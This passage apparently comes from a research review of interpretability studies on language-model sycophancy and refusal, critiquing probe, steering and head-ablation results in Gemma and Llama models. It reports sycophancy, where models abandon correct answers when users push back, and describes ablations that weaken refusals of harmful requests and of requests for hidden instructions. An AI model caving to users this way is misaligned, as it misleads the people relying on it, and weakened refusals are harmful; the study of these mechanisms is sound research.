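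Pandey's data also show that the sycophancy rate can change while the heads involved stay much the same. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer fine-tuning, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the older model. The number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the activation direction associated with sycophancy raised the rate by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the mechanism for the behaviour.

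### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Sycophancy about facts may differ from sycophancy about opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) present this as a question about double dissociation. They tested whether what they learned from one kind of sycophancy transferred to the other, but did not ablate anything.

In the conversations Baez and colleagues used, a user stated a falsehood or a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user replied with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." Gemma-3-12B-IT or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote the next reply. For each model and each kind of statement, they collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it did not.

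They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise sycophantic replies from the model's activations. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also built a steering vector from each kind and recorded how far it could move each sycophancy rate, in percentage points:

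| Model | Learned from | AUC, factual | AUC, opinion | Steering range, factual | Steering range, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 68 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 | 64 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 | 11 | 59 |

Probes trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 0.98 and 0.95 on the two kinds in Gemma and 0.92 on each in Llama. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly and Llama represents them more separately.

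If the steering ranges are read as an effect matrix, both column comparisons for Llama suggest a separation, because each kind of sycophancy responds more to its own vector than to the other vector. But only the opinion vector clearly affects its own kind of sycophancy more than the other kind. The factual vector moves factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19.

The probes could also be detecting stock phrases of apology, because Baez and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the reply, after the model had already given in or held firm. A classifier given only the words of the reply scored 0.97 and 0.91 in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. Good transfer in Gemma could mean that the model apologises in the same words for both kinds. Training the word-based classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would show how much transfer the wording alone produces.

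Steering is less open to this objection because it changes what the model does. Baez and colleagues also used only steering strengths at which at most 10 per cent of replies fitted neither category, which guards against counting incoherent replies as honest. They did not test whether the steered models still agreed with true statements, so the vectors may have the same fault as Buchan's.

#### Transfer and ablation

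Transfer can show that two behaviours use the same representation. If a vector learned from factual sycophancy also changes opinion sycophancy, later layers respond to that direction in both cases. Ablation can't show this, because removing a head might break both behaviours even if the head sends a different signal for each. Pandey found signs of such heads in five models. Many of the same heads ranked highly for sycophancy, factual lying and agreement with opinions, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with an absolute cosine below 0.14.

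Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on particular parts of a model, but transfer can't. Two behaviours could rely on separate groups of heads that write the same direction. Every probe and vector would then transfer between the behaviours, even though ablating each group separately would produce a perfect double dissociation. Two behaviours with unrelated directions could also fail together if the same heads write both directions and an experimenter ablates those heads. The transfer results therefore don't predict what ablation would do in Gemma or Llama.

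### Warmth, flattery and fear of conflict

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive. They had Gemma-2-9B-it respond to 948 social situations while playing someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A probe could identify the role perfectly from layer 14 onward. But removing the directions that distinguished the roles had less than 7 per cent of the effect of zeroing the whole layer's output. The model could represent the roles separately without depending on those directions.

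They also zeroed 96 attention heads one at a time. If $D(h,t)$ is how far the model's next-token probabilities shift in role $t$ when head $h$ is missing, the selectivity ratio is

$$S(h,t) = \frac{D(h,t)}{\text{mean of } D(h,\cdot) \text{ over the other two roles}}.$$

Jain and colleagues found 26 heads selective for warmth and none selective for the other two roles, so there is no double dissociation. They count any ratio above 1 as evidence of selectivity, but every head exceeds 1 for at least one role unless its three effects are equal, so the count of 26 must rest on a stricter cutoff. Even those 26 heads may only show that any disturbance affects the warmth prompts more strongly. Dividing each $D(h,t)$ by the average effect of random heads in that role would correct for this.

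A second measure, the specificity ratio, divides the effect of zeroing a head by the effect of replacing its output with its average. The ratio is high when replacement by the average does little harm compared with zeroing, so a high value means that the average can substitute for the head's information. Jain and colleagues interpret a high value the opposite way. Neither ratio measures whether the model agrees less, so this study adds little evidence about separate circuits for different kinds of sycophancy.

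### Refusals and their phrasing

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report the clearest crossed pattern for a disposition. They compared two ablations in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. The refusal rates, in per cent, were:

| | Harmful requests | Questions about the model |
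|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100 | 100 |
| First ablation | 55 | 100 |
| Second ablation | 95 | 35 |

Random ablations left the rates at their baselines. The drops were 45 and 65 points and the cross-effects were 0 and 5, so the table passes every row and column comparison.

These rates come from a program that identifies refusals by their wording. Khindkar and Povarova also had a language model judge the replies. Before the second ablation, this judge classed 65 per cent of replies to questions about the tested model as formal refusals and 35 per cent as deflections. Afterwards, it classed 40 per cent as refusals, 50 per cent as deflections and 10 per cent as neither. The tested model still declined to answer in 90 per cent of its replies, so most of the 65-point drop measured by the program was a change of phrasing.

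The judge also rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The first ablation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). The second raised compliance on questions about the model by only 0.20, and its interval of −0.15 to 0.55 includes zero. By this measure, the evidence supports only a single dissociation. Each category also had only 10 to 20 prompts, so one reply could move a rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.
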